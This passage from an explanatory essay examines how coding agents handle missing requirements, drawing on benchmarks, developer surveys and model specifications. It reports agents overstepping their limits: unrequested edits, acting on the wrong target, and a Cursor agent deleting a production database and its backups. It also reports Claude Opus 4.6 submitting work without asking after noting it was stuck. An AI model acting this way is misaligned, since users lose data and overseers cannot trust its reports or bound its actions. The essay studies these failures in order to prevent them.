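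These gains probably overstate how much asking questions helps in ordinary work. Some of the missing information was how to start the program and what form its output should take, details that had to be exactly right to pass the tests. The instructions also told the agent to ask about such details. The simulated client knew every requirement, and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. In the invoicing firm, the developer might have to ask the finance team and could come back with a vague answer.

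To find out whether agents understood the replies, Li and colleagues quizzed a separate copy of each agent on the requirements. The agents' software met 86% to 91% of the requirements they explained correctly, depending on the model, and 34% to 68% of those they explained wrongly. Agents wrongly explained 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. A developer could use the same check before a long run by asking the agent to explain when the service converts currencies and what happens to old invoices.

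### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent that doesn't notice a gap won't ask about it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this in April with 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous rule or two contradictory instructions. The agent had a tool for asking a person, but the tool gave an answer only if the question concerned one of the gaps. These are the results for the software tasks:

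| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Success collapsed partly because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could hardly ever resolve by guessing, and partly because the agent had to resolve all of them. An agent with an independent 35% chance of resolving each gap has only a 1.5% chance of resolving four out of four. Many gaps in ordinary work have an obvious default, so agents should do better there.

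The agents in SWE-Clar did far better, but they were mostly newer and had instructions to question the client before coding. Asking at the start works only if the agent can also explore the code or data. On the database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% with only the task description. A developer can get some of the benefit of both exploring and asking early by having the agent read the code and ask its questions before it edits anything, which Claude Code's plan mode allows.

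Even then, some requirements will come up later. In the original Upwork conversations where clients revealed requirements after their first message, on average 69% of those requirements came in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, when the freelancer might already have started building.

Missing limits are especially hard to notice. For Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, five models worked on 48 mostly practical computer tasks in four harnesses, with different parts of the instructions missing or ambiguous. The agents got no replies to their questions:

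| What the instructions lacked | Task finished | Limits respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear limits (stated but ambiguous) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any mention of the limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent with no goal usually gets stuck, so somebody finds out. It's harder to notice when an agent doesn't know the limits, because it finishes as often as it would if it knew them, and nothing in its work shows that it broke a rule.

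Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would help agents by replacing each run that asked a question with the same system's results under full instructions. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the instructions had left out the goal, but only from zero to 3.2% when they had left out the limits. The second gain is so small that it implies only roughly one run in 25 asked a question. Zero is also a harsh score, because the agents had to obey rules that nobody had told them. But real employers have unwritten rules too, and an agent will often learn about one only after breaking it.

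### Where developers want a pause

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers were more likely to want check-ins for problems they had already met. Among those who had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted a check-in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Among those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

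Developers in the survey most often wanted a pause before critical code, but that isn't among the three most common reasons Claude Code pauses to ask. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, which summarises Anthropic's usage study, 35% of Claude Code's pauses offered a choice between approaches, 21% sought diagnostic information and 13% clarified a vague request. These are shares of pauses and the survey's are shares of developers, so the percentages aren't comparable. Permission prompts provide some pauses before critical code, but auto mode removes most of the prompts.

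The agent may also be wrong to ask about a choice between approaches. Developers who delegate the whole invoicing job may not care which library produces the PDF, while those who care about design would want to hear about the money format. The agent can't tell which kind of developer it is working for unless the request says so.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, models should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025).

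The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand people's intentions to act sensibly when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. OpenAI also expects models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

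For the invoicing job, this guidance seems to favour looking for evidence before asking. The agent might find an old message in which the finance team explains how it counts revenue. But context can also mislead, because a quick fix the developer approved last month may not be acceptable when the agent converts old invoices.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is similar to the old one in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Sunday exchange rate is a small example of a difficult case, since a sensible agent could either ask or continue.

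Darwin AI reports that Anthropic trains Claude to recognise when it is unsure and to ask for help. In HiL-Bench, however, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work without asking for help. This happened in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems.

More training might help. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After this training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

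### Unrequested changes

Most overstepping is less serious than deleting a database. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers cited unrequested changes as a reason for intervening, 35% cited files the agent shouldn't touch, and 34% cited risky or destructive commands.

Suppose the agent is adding currencies to the invoice PDF and also tidies up the rounding in the revenue report. The new code may be neater, but last year's totals shift by a few pence and the developer has to find out why. The developer could prevent this by letting the agent edit only the PDF files. The test that last year's reports come out unchanged would also catch it, but only after the agent had made the change.

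Extra changes are harder to spot in a one-shot task because the request doesn't say which parts of the code the agent needs to edit. An agent adding currencies has a good reason to edit the revenue report, so the developer has to read the change to see whether the agent went too far.

### Acting on the wrong target

An edit is usually easy to undo, but a command can delete data that isn't in any version history. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on routine operations work, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instructions stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The agents could act without asking for approval.

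Agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of runs, by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than necessary. Among only the runs in which they acted, the range was 56% to 68%. How precisely the instructions identified the target mattered most. When the instructions named it uniquely, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%, and agents changed a wrong target in 75.1%.

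Higher stakes barely changed how often agents acted, from 65.5% of runs when a mistake would do little damage to 64.0% when it could affect a shared or production system. Agents asked more questions when the target was unclear, but not when the danger was greater. This behavior doesn't suit the developers who want agents to pause before critical changes.

The harness affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it.

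The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, which are smaller or older than the best agents of late 2026, and most runs used deliberately vague instructions. The rates therefore don't predict how often a current agent will damage a real system, but the runs show that an agent can carry out a command competently on the wrong object.

### A deleted production database

A 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses relied on, shows how much damage an agent can do when it oversteps. In Ji and colleagues' account, a Cursor agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The user meant the work to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that. The agent instead acted on the production system and deleted the company's database and its volume-level backups, which disrupted the rental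 businesses.

A clearer instruction might have helped, but restricting the agent's access would have been more reliable. If its credentials had worked only in staging, it couldn't have deleted the production database, however it interpreted its task. Backups that the agent couldn't access would have limited the damage even if the database was lost.

An approval prompt would have been weaker protection, because a tired developer might have approved it. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. They recommend keeping a person involved in changes to shared systems, and having the operating system block or hold dangerous commands in case both the model and the harness fail to stop them.

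In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, but only 53% restricted what agents could access and 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

If the agent practices converting the old invoices on a copy and has no password for the live database, it can't damage the real invoices. But restricting its access wouldn't stop it from using the wrong day's exchange rate in the revenue report, because it needs permission to edit the report to do the job.
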